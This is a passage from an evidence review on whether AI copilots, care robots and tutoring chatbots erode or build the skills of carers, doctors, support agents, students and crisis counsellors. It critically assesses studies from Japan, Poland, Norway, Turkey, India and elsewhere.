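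The subsidy-based estimates are also suspiciously large. Eggleston and colleagues plausibly suggest that homes in areas where hiring was hard were keener to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in an ordinary comparison. But about a third of all homes reported a problem keeping staff, so a fall of 26 points would nearly eliminate the problem. The margin of error on that figure runs from about 2 to 50 points. The estimate for non-regular care workers is in logarithms, and converting it exactly gives almost three times as many workers, not twice as many. A few bed monitors seem unlikely to have had that effect, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

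Three of the same economists had looked more directly at care in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), which surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute. As homes adopted more robots, fewer employees left, staff restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had bed sores. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a think tank's summary of the research, puts the reduction in bed sores at 26% and in falls at night at 7%. It also reports 3% fewer full-time care workers. Robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more.

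These are correlations from a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic, and they measure care quality, not skill. The drop in restraint is the result most relevant to relational care, because a carer who can calm a confused resident has less need to restrain them. But a bed monitor also reduces the need for restraint by warning staff when someone gets up, even if the staff are no better at calming residents. Lee and colleagues concluded that robots shifted carers' effort towards tasks that need a "human touch". If so, carers may be getting more practice at those tasks, but the finding is not evidence of how well they do them.

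### A care home that gave up on its robots

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home for the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes watching how staff cared for residents before, during and after the robot trials. The home tried Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound; and Pepper, a humanoid robot that helped with recreation. Wright calls these attempts failures.

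The staff had good reason to want help, since they lifted some residents eight times a day and 86% of staff complained of back pain. But Wright, quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, writes that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start the robots, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them in use and put them away afterwards. The home's director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work.

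Wright's fieldwork covers the periods before, during and after the robots' use, all of which are needed to test for erosion. But Wright studied how the home organised care and did not measure anyone's skill. The staff also relied on the robots too little to lose much skill by using them.

Wright has also argued that robots like Pepper could make it easier to bring in migrant carers, by helping to bridge differences of language and culture, while making care work less secure and less valued. Eggleston and colleagues' data, which allow a partial check, show that 21% of homes with robots had hired foreign workers in 2017, compared with 14% of other homes. The robots probably did not cause this difference, because the subsidy-based estimate was close to zero. However, that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction.

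### How the findings fit together

The care home Wright studied tested a lifting robot and two robots for company and recreation, whereas the link between robots and staffing in Lee and colleagues' surveys was strongest for monitoring robots. A home that gave up its robots would probably appear in a later survey as a home without any, so the surveys may undercount failures.

Alarms troubled Swedish carers, while Japanese homes with monitors seemed to do well. Differences in technology can't fully explain this, because a Japanese bed monitor and a Swedish motion alarm do much the same job. Either one may prevent one resident's fall and interrupt another resident's conversation. The Japanese surveys counted falls, bed sores and staff, so they would pick up prevented falls but miss interrupted conversations. The Swedish workers were describing their own day, so they naturally dwelt on the interruptions.

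In January 2020 Eggleston and colleagues surveyed managers of more than 700 Japanese nursing homes, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their psychological burden. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that managers' answers alone would overstate the benefit.

In the same government survey, 32% of workers said that monitoring robots meant fewer visits to residents' rooms. Some of those visits would only have woken a resident at night, but others may have been a resident's main human contact that evening. A count of visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

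Japanese homes with robots also tended to have other advantages. They were larger, and more of them had a human resources manager (68% compared with 58% of other homes) and were improving wages to keep staff (59% compared with 45%). The ordinary comparison adjusts for these differences, but probably not for everything that makes a home well organised. Having more staff may also make alarms less disruptive, since a colleague can answer one while a carer finishes a conversation.

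### What the better experiences had in common

The successful Swedish team had one system that replaced most of the old routines, although the team still kept a paper binder in people's homes. The other teams had to use several systems at once. Nurses in Nanjing also complained about records scattered across systems that did not sync. A new app gives carers more to check if they still have to use the paper list.

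Filtering alarms seems to help even without an integrated system. Another Swedish home care team had scattered records, but designated colleagues handled its alarms, and its members reported fewer interruptions. Frennert and Skagert recommend that employers track how many alarms go off, who answers them and what care they interrupt, and treat the burden as the organisation's problem. Alarms are easy to count, and managers could use the count as an early warning that carers are being distracted.

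Carers also needed time and training to use the technology. The nurse in Nanjing who gained more time to listen did so only after she became proficient, and several of her colleagues described the hospital's training as superficial or too theoretical. They learned more from one another, including at meetings they organised themselves. In Sweden, technical work became a burden when added to a full schedule.

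The effect on relational skill probably depends most on which part of the work the technology takes over. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy lifting and indirect tasks but worried about robots that bathe, feed or keep residents company. The blood pressure monitor in Nanjing did a clinical task well but removed a reason to sit with the patient. Online grocery shopping in Sweden replaced an errand that carers did alone with an activity they could share with the person they were looking after.

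## What happened when AI help was switched off in other skilled work

None of the care studies so far scored people's skill before a tool arrived, while they used it and again without it. Researchers in other fields have come closer. In Poland, experienced doctors who had begun using AI on some days found fewer precancerous growths on the days without it than they had before. Customer support agents whose AI system crashed seemed to work faster than they had before they ever used it. Turkish school students who practised maths with a chatbot did worse in an exam without it, but only if the chatbot had given them answers freely. The agents' work is the closest to emotional support, because they often talk with upset people.

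### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate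 without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A comment on the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may not have been busier, since they had stopped doing screening examinations, but their patients may have been different. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes an adenoma less likely, but more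 of them were men, which makes one more likely. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, although the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The records didn't show how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, so more hurried examinations could also explain the fall.

Other details make a general loss of skill less certain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Most of the drop came from the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell furthest, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance.

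In one of several letters to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as examining the whole surface of the bowel. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, which clinical trials should now test.

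### What happened in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to a full test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

The table shows the percentage of examinations in which doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, and the Norwegian trial counted any polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

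| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors barely changed. The less experienced ones found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their detection rate was not significantly different from where it started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. They had also gained about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, so AI might have held back learning that would otherwise have raised their rate. The trial had no comparison group to test this, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

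Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On this view, AI makes doctors less vigilant while it is part of their routine, and the effect fades once they no longer use it. Patients examined on the days without AI would still be worse off, but the doctors would not have lost any skill.

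The Polish results also show how a study can overstate a tool's benefit. Comparing examinations with and without AI after its introduction would have suggested a gain of about three points, although the same doctors had done better without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this problem inflated the benefits reported in earlier randomised trials of AI. A helpline could make the same error if it compared conversations with and without a copilot only after counsellors had got used to it.

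Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates did not change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

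### Customer support agents during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers ran small businesses in the United States. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and customers sometimes swore or typed in capitals.

Starting mainly in late 2020, the company gave some agents a copilot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. Its developers trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, and favoured replies that expressed empathy. Agents followed 38% of its suggestions on average, and resolved 15% more problems per hour with it. The weakest fifth improved by 36%, while the strongest fifth barely improved.

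These figures measure performance with the copilot. To find out whether the agents had learned anything, the economists looked at system outages, which could last from a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, agents finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had the copilot. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster during outages, but those who had used it for three months were. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month became faster even during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

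The most likely explanation is that agents picked up useful phrases and questions and saw how customers reacted to them. Managers had always given weekly feedback, but they could review only a few chats and often told agents to work faster without explaining how. The copilot suggested something specific to say when the agent needed it. Regular, specific help also kept skills from fading in the motivational interviewing studies.

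But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems at those times. The agents seemed to gain more speed without the copilot (15% to 25%) than with it (10% to 15%), which suggests that something other than learning contributed. The agents who followed the suggestions most closely may also have been more eager to learn.

The study's biggest limitation as evidence about emotional support is that the economists could measure only how long each chat lasted during outages, not whether the agent solved the problem or the customer was satisfied. A quicker answer to a payroll question is usually better, but a shorter conversation may help a grieving person less.

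Other results bear more closely on relational skill, though they too cover only the period when the copilot was working. Customers' messages became about half a standard deviation friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The tone of the agents' messages hardly changed, since it was already very positive, and customers' survey ratings stayed the same. New agents were also less likely to quit, which would help an employer keep people who can do the work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the company may have given the copilot to people it expected to stay.

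The best agents, who had the most skill to lose, solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and got slightly lower ratings with the copilot. They still came to follow its suggestions as readily as everyone else. The economists suspect that some accepted a suggestion because it was easier than thinking of a better reply. The study did not report the best agents' performance during outages separately, so it can't show whether their unassisted skill suffered.

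### Maths practice with answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with course books only, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4. The tutor was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

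The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| | Practice, with any AI help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28 | 32 |
| Chatbot that gave answers | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the books-only group in practice and 17% lower in the exam, a small loss (about d = 0.2). The tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no difference in the exam.

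The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the loss. It solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but students did no worse in the exam on the types of problem where its reasoning was most often wrong. Students most often asked it for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that they had copied solutions without working through them. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students would probably be more tempted to copy from it.

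Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

This study has the strongest design of the three because it randomly assigned classes, but it tested whether AI prevents people from learning, not whether it erodes what they already know. The exam came straight after practice, so the study provides little evidence about longer-term retention. The tutor had both the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

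### Experiments and reviews from 2026

Several newer experiments found similar losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with their first 12 fraction problems then solved fewer problems alone, and skipped more, than people who never had it. The researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but some in the AI group could have avoided exclusion by submitting the AI's answers. The researchers ran a second experiment to address this flaw. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may have asked more often.

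How well people perform without AI seems to depend a great deal on how they used it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people on a board game. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). But people who explained their reasoning to the AI in at least 40% of their messages later outperformed players who had never had AI help (d = 0.59). Players chose for themselves whether to explain their reasoning, so those who did may just have been more thoughtful players.

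Preventing losses is easier than producing gains. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that AI tools that withhold answers can stop people from doing worse later, but that earlier studies had not shown that people who used such tools did better than people with no AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a lasting benefit from AI maths tutoring only when it was part of a structured programme of practice, and that result was of borderline statistical significance.

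Reviewers consider the evidence from real workplaces to be weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the case for deskilling as one contested study, an analogy with aviation, and some small or correlational findings, and notes that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

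### What carries over to comforting people

The support agents who followed the AI most closely seemed to learn the most, while the maths students who took an AI's answers learned less. One explanation is that the agents could reuse what they copied. An agent who copies a good question sees how the customer responds and can ask the next customer the same thing, but a student can't use the answer to one equation to solve the next.

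Emotional support has some of both. A volunteer who sends a drafted question such as "What has today been like for you?" may learn to ask more open questions. But a reflection of what a caller has just said is useful only in that conversation, and the skill lies in working out what to reflect. A volunteer who always lets software do that is in much the same position as the student. Hints might avoid this problem, and AI coaches for helpers work on a similar principle.

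Feedback is also much poorer in emotional support. A maths exam has right answers, a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, and an agent can usually see whether the customer's software works again. Someone in distress may say "thanks, that helps" out of politeness, and a crisis volunteer rarely finds out how they were the next day. Volunteers would find it harder to tell which of an AI's suggestions were worth learning from, and they would be less likely to notice their skill fading. Even the maths students, who had just sat an exam, misjudged how much they had learned.

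Budzyń and colleagues' Polish study cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, perhaps because they were waiting for it to point something out. A counsellor who expects a draft reply might similarly listen less closely. But a caller who feels unheard may say so or hang up, whereas a doctor can miss an adenoma without any sign that something is wrong.

Even if counsellors did lose skill, an employer might not be able to detect it. It takes about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a standard calculation. A helpline that rated each conversation as good or poor would need about as many conversations to detect a decline of the same size, and would first have to agree on what counts as a good one.

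## AI that drafts replies for crisis counsellors

In March 2025 a crisis hotline in India gave its counsellors a copilot that works much like the one the customer support agents used. Clients write to the hotline on WhatsApp about suicidal thoughts, loneliness or family conflict, so the copilot's drafts are themselves emotional support. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) collected counsellors' opinions of the copilot and compared its drafts with the messages counsellors sent. They did not test how well counsellors worked without it.

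### How a counsellor uses the copilot

The Vandrevala Foundation runs the hotline, which is free and open at all hours. Volunteers and paid staff answer messages, sometimes in several chats at once, and more than 200 of them have had access to the copilot.

A counsellor can ask for a draft at any point in a chat. It appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send it as it is, edit it or discard it. In one case, the counsellor kept the draft's acknowledgement of how overwhelming it must be to feel blamed all the time and its offer of support, but cut the closing question about what the client would like to talk about next.

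Counsellors who work this way still have to read what the client wrote and judge whether the draft suits it, but they no longer have to come up with the wording. How much practice they lose depends on how often they ask for drafts, which varied widely among the 20 counsellors the researchers interviewed. By March 2026, about a year after the launch, six had requested fewer than 100 drafts and one had requested more than 10,000.

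The researchers also watched eight half-hour sessions of live counselling, received 56 survey responses and analysed 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors.

### What the counsellors thought of it

In the survey, 98.2% of respondents (all but one) found the copilot helpful, and 69.6% agreed that it had improved their counselling skills. Four people disagreed and the rest were neutral.

| Counselling experience | Respondents | Agreed it improved their skills | Average rating out of 5 |
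|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20 | 75.0% | 3.90 |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | 76.9% | 3.77 |
| 1 to 3 years | 16 | 62.5% | 3.75 |
| Over 3 years | 7 | 57.1% | 3.57 |

The average rating for skill fell by only a third of a point with experience, which would make sense if novices had the most to learn from the drafts. But the most experienced group has seven people, so one answer a point higher would have raised its average by 0.14.

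The survey probably makes the copilot look better than it is. It went only to counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, and the hotline's leadership helped recruit them. One of the paper's authors works for the foundation. The survey also went out in April and May 2025, within three months of the launch, when respondents could hardly have known whether their skills were fading.

Counsellors were more ambivalent in interviews. Seventeen of the 20 described some gain in skill and 11 worried about losing skill, so at least eight did both. One volunteer with less than six months' experience, who expected to move to phone calls eventually, feared that by relying on the copilot "I will not really be able to develop my own skills". Another new volunteer avoided the tool because they wanted to learn crisis counselling for themselves. The counts of 17 and 11 may be a little high,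 because the researchers counted a theme for a participant if any one of three coders marked it. The interviewees also included people who rarely used the copilot, so they were likely to be more sceptical than the survey's respondents.

Counsellors mostly described benefits that helped them cope with the work. In the survey, 83.9% said the copilot helped them structure and phrase their sentences, and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. One interviewee had missed the significance of a client's absent husband until a draft drew attention to it. Another said they sometimes sped up and forgot "the empathy part", and the copilot reminded them to bring it back. That counsellor had requested fewer than 100 drafts in total, so an occasional reminder may be enough to help.

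The most common complaints were that drafts were repetitive (23.2%) and missed the context (17.9%). Some counsellors also found that the copilot suggested coping techniques before the client had a chance to talk. Motivational interviewing trains counsellors not to do this, so a novice who learned from these drafts could pick up the habit along with some good phrases.

Counsellors disagreed about using the copilot in emergencies. Among those with less than six months' experience, 45.0% agreed that it helped them keep clients safe, compared with 85.7% of those with more than three years. One newcomer, who had requested between 500 and 1,000 drafts, did not use it in high-risk cases because writing a good reply was quicker than waiting for a draft. That may well be the right decision for the client, but it leaves the counsellor to write alone in the hardest cases, the arrangement that worried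 Bainbridge.

### What they did with the drafts

To see how counsellors changed the drafts, Pham and colleagues compared each draft with the message that followed, scoring their word overlap from 0 to 1. They set aside 70.5% of the 94,209 messages, some where the counsellor had rejected the draft and others where the message was almost identical to it, with a score above 0.9.

The 70.5% figure combines counsellors who wrote their own reply with counsellors who sent the AI's draft, so it is not the share of drafts that counsellors accepted. The paper does not give separate figures. This is a serious gap, because the more drafts counsellors send unchanged, the less practice they get at finding words. Pham and colleagues write that counsellors frequently accepted the suggestions, but their published figures show only that counsellors sent at most 70.5% of them nearly unchanged.

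The remaining 27,778 messages had substantial edits. A language model sorted these edits into types, and the researchers checked a random sample of its decisions. A message could have more than one type of edit.

| What the counsellor did | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an empathy statement | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
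| Added an empathy statement | 7.5% |

(The paper appears to have calculated these shares from about 27,000 messages. Using all 27,778 would lower the first two to 53.5% and 32.5%.)

Counsellors cut empathy statements more than four times as often as they added them. This may not have made the messages colder, because drafts often contained two or three sentences of sympathy, which can sound insincere when they appear in every message. Removing a question can also be good listening. Some counsellors removed or softened questions early in a chat to build rapport and let the client lead, although others liked the questions.

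These edits are the best evidence in the study that counsellors were still using their judgement, but they come from less than a third of the messages. Editing also exercises only part of the skill, since it is usually easier to see what is wrong with a sentence than to think of a better one while someone in distress waits.

Pham and colleagues also mention earlier work at the same hotline in which the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures. They give no reference, and there seems to be no published account of the measures, who scored the chats or what the comparison was. Even if the result is sound, it applies only to counselling done with the copilot.

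### Clients who suspect they are talking to an AI

A client may care whether a person chose the words, even if the words are good. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined 75,777 conversations at the same hotline from May 2024 to March 2025. Human counsellors wrote all the replies without AI assistance, although the researchers could not rule out that a few had used it against the hotline's rules.

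A language model identified 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Since these clients were talking to people, the rise probably reflects growing public familiarity with chatbots. Of these clients, 250 said they wanted a human and two said they would prefer an AI. Most of the others only asked whether they were talking to an AI.

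Clients tended to become suspicious when counsellors left a question unanswered, repeated themselves or wrote impersonal replies. Shah and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads and standard safety scripts may be partly responsible. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the chats. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts had similar complaints, and their bad experiences usually involved messages that felt robotic or poorly tailored to them. Counsellors can evidently seem robotic without using AI, so a copilot that personalised replies might reduce suspicion. However, the Indian counsellors complained of repetition and missed context, which suggests that their copilot did not reliably personalise replies.

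Most counsellors responded to the suspicion by reassuring the client. After being reassured, 82% of clients became less suspicious or moved on. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, only 48% moved on, and the others pressed the point, became frustrated or left. Counsellors chose how to respond, so the clients they didn't answer may already have been harder to satisfy.

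Copilots make this reassurance harder to give. "I assure you; this is not ai!" was a truthful answer in the conversations that Shah and colleagues studied. The same answer would be misleading from a counsellor who had just sent an unedited AI draft, and a fuller answer might not satisfy a client who wants a human. One of the 20 counsellors whom Pham and colleagues interviewed said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences", and 14 had cut back on the copilot after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI.

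### HAILEY, an earlier experiment with peer supporters

The strongest evidence that AI suggestions can improve supportive messages comes from a 2021 experiment, run before ChatGPT existed and published in a journal in 2023. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online platform where people with mental health problems support one another. Most such supporters have no training.

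All the participants received a short lesson in empathy, then wrote replies to ten real posts from the platform, none about suicide or self-harm. The researchers randomly assigned 139 participants to get help from HAILEY, a tool that suggests changes to a reply as the person writes it. If someone had written "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!" or adding a question about whether the poster had talked to their boss. Unlike the Indian copilot, which can write a whole message from scratch, HAILEY starts from what the supporter has already written.

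Replies written with HAILEY scored 1.77 for empathy on average, compared with 1.48 for replies without it. This 19.6% increase, for which the study is known, amounts to 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Software assigned the scores, and it might favour the kind of phrase that similar software suggests. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with HAILEY 46.9% of the time and those written without it 37.4% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. This advantage is smaller, but the evidence is more convincing because the judges were the kind of people who might receive such messages.

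The gain was larger among the 91 participants who said they found it hard to write supportive replies. They averaged 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, a rise of 38.9%. Participants who reported no difficulty averaged 1.60 without HAILEY and 1.79 with it, so the two groups scored almost the same when they had help. But Sharma and colleagues asked about difficulty after the writing, when HAILEY could already have changed how hard it felt. They also chose this comparison after the experiment, so the 38.9% is less reliable than the overall result.

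Among participants whose use of HAILEY fitted a clear pattern, 22% never consulted it, and only 2.6% consulted and used it for every post. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that people did not become too reliant on the tool. Those who never consulted it wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13, and Sharma and colleagues suggested that these participants might have benefited from it. However, participants who had no access to HAILEY averaged 1.48. The people who ignored it were probably less skilled or less motivated to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole gap between them and its frequent users to the tool.

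The experiment took about 20 minutes and did not test participants' unassisted skill afterwards. It ended with a survey in which 69.8% of participants said they felt more confident about supporting others. Sharma and colleagues suggested that such tools can improve people's opportunities to learn, and some participants described lessons they had drawn, such as showing empathy before giving advice. But confidence is a poor guide to learning, as it was for the Turkish maths students. Asking participants to reply to two extra posts without HAILEY would have shown whether its users had learned anything, although a 20-minute experiment is too short to show whether they would lose skill over months of use.

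The researchers also gave 30 people a version that scored the empathy of their replies without suggesting wording. Human and automatic ratings differed on whether it helped, and participants found it less useful as a guide to what to do. That is one reason developers might prefer to suggest wording, even if people learn more by finding their own.

### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Doctors and nurses also increasingly get AI drafts to help them answer questions that patients send through hospital websites and apps. Much of this work is giving medical information, but worried patients also want to feel understood. Studies of these tools provide figures on whether people adopt what a draft contains, which are missing for the Indian hotline.

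In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 58% of the messages from an AI draft and the rest from a blank page. Only 43% of the messages that started from a draft kept more than a tenth of its text, which is about a quarter of all messages sent. This could easily be missed in a tool's usage statistics, because a clinician who opens a draft and rewrites nearly all of it still counts as a user.

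In one example from the study, a clinician did the emotional as well as the medical work. A patient with a recent norovirus infection asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft explained how long the virus lasts and advised waiting. The clinician's reply opened with "How annoying that you have had stomach flu", recommended a longer wait, explained what would happen if the result was high, and invited further questions.

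The low uptake seems typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Many felt the drafts lightened their workload, but measurements did not consistently show time savings. These clinicians probably got more writing practice than the counsellors in India, but this can't be confirmed because the hotline's acceptance rate is missing.

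Doctors and crisis counsellors have good reasons to use drafted replies differently. A doctor's reply depends on test results and local procedures that the software may not have, and patients don't expect an answer within a minute. A drafted sentence of sympathy is more likely to fit a stranger's situation well enough to send, especially when a counsellor has three chats open. Crisis counsellors may therefore lose more practice than doctors do.

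Clinicians don't always check drafts carefully, though. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts themselves, and told the AI how to revise others. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors sometimes trusted them too readily (automation bias). Telling the AI what to change took less effort than direct editing but introduced more errors.

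Automation bias also makes edits an unreliable measure of whether a draft matches what the clinician would have written, since a clinician may leave a sentence in just because it is already there. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by comparing the draft with a reply that an expert wrote independently. Software identifies the points the two share, the points the expert would have to add to the draft and the points they would have to delete. The score is twice the number of shared points, divided by that figure plus the number of deletions and additions. If the expert made four points and the draft made five, with two in common, the expert would have to delete three points and add two, so the score would be 4 ÷ (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.44. A perfect match would score 1.

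A hotline could use the same idea to study its counsellors. If they sometimes wrote a reply before seeing the software's draft, researchers could check whether the counsellors' own replies became more like the drafts over time, or shorter and vaguer.

Draft quality is less of a concern. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that raters often judged AI drafts to be as informative as clinicians' replies and more empathic. Good drafts help clinicians and counsellors perform better while using the tool, but also give them less reason to write their own replies when they are tired.

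### Measuring counsellors' unassisted skill

Studies of copilots for emotional support have so far measured assisted performance, edits and opinions. None of those described here tested the same helpers without the tool after a period of use, so whether copilots erode or build unassisted skill is still unknown, although that skill can be tracked.

Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, used records from 2015 to 2020 to follow volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text service. The service assigns people to counsellors at random, so counsellors can't improve their results by choosing easier conversations. A language model scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed closely with those of human judges. The researchers compared each counsellor's first 50 conversations with their latest 50.

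On average the volunteers improved, but 36% did not. This is more encouraging than the flat results of professional therapists, but it covers only the volunteers who stayed for at least 125 conversations, about a quarter of the total. The score also measures how the conversation ended, not the skill itself. Because many counsellors improve without a copilot, steady scores in a copilot study could hide lost learning.

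Nguyen and colleagues also found the moments in each volunteer's early conversations after which the person seemed most likely to leave, and compared how the volunteer handled similar moments later. Changes at these moments distinguished improving volunteers from the others somewhat better than changes at random moments did. The difference was small: in unsuccessful conversations, accuracy was 59% against 56%, where guessing would give 50%. If the finding holds, the Indian interviewees may be handing over the moments from which they would learn most, since 18 of the 20 said they turned to the copilot when they felt stuck. Alternatively, a good draft at such a moment may teach them something, as the copilot seems to have done for the customer support agents who kept working during outages.

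The Indian hotline already has much of the data it would need to find out whether its copilot erodes counsellors' skills. It has tens of thousands of conversations from before the copilot, and its counsellors still write some messages themselves. Comparing their own messages before and after the launch would not be enough, because counsellors decide when to ask for a draft. If they ask for one whenever a chat is difficult, their unassisted messages will come from easier chats and make them seem more skilled than they are. The hotline could solve this by switching the copilot off at random for some shifts, provided that clients still got prompt replies.

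Volunteers who joined after March 2025 are harder to study because they have no earlier conversations to use as a baseline. Researchers would have to compare them with earlier recruits at the same stage, or score their first phone calls, where volunteers would have to choose their own words.

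## AI that coaches helpers instead of writing for them

One of the Indian crisis counsellors Pham and colleagues interviewed also used a separate AI tool to write quiz questions and rehearse counselling in role-plays. Tools built for rehearsing counselling usually combine a simulated patient with an AI coach. Unlike HAILEY and the hotline copilot, they leave the wording to helpers, who keep practising and also get regular feedback. Regular feedback stopped counsellors' skills from fading after motivational interviewing courses.

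Three recent experiments tested whether people can learn a skill from AI coaching. In each, software scored conversations that people held without help after the coaching. These experiments can't show whether coaching keeps experienced carers from losing skills they already have.

### Feeling empathy and showing it

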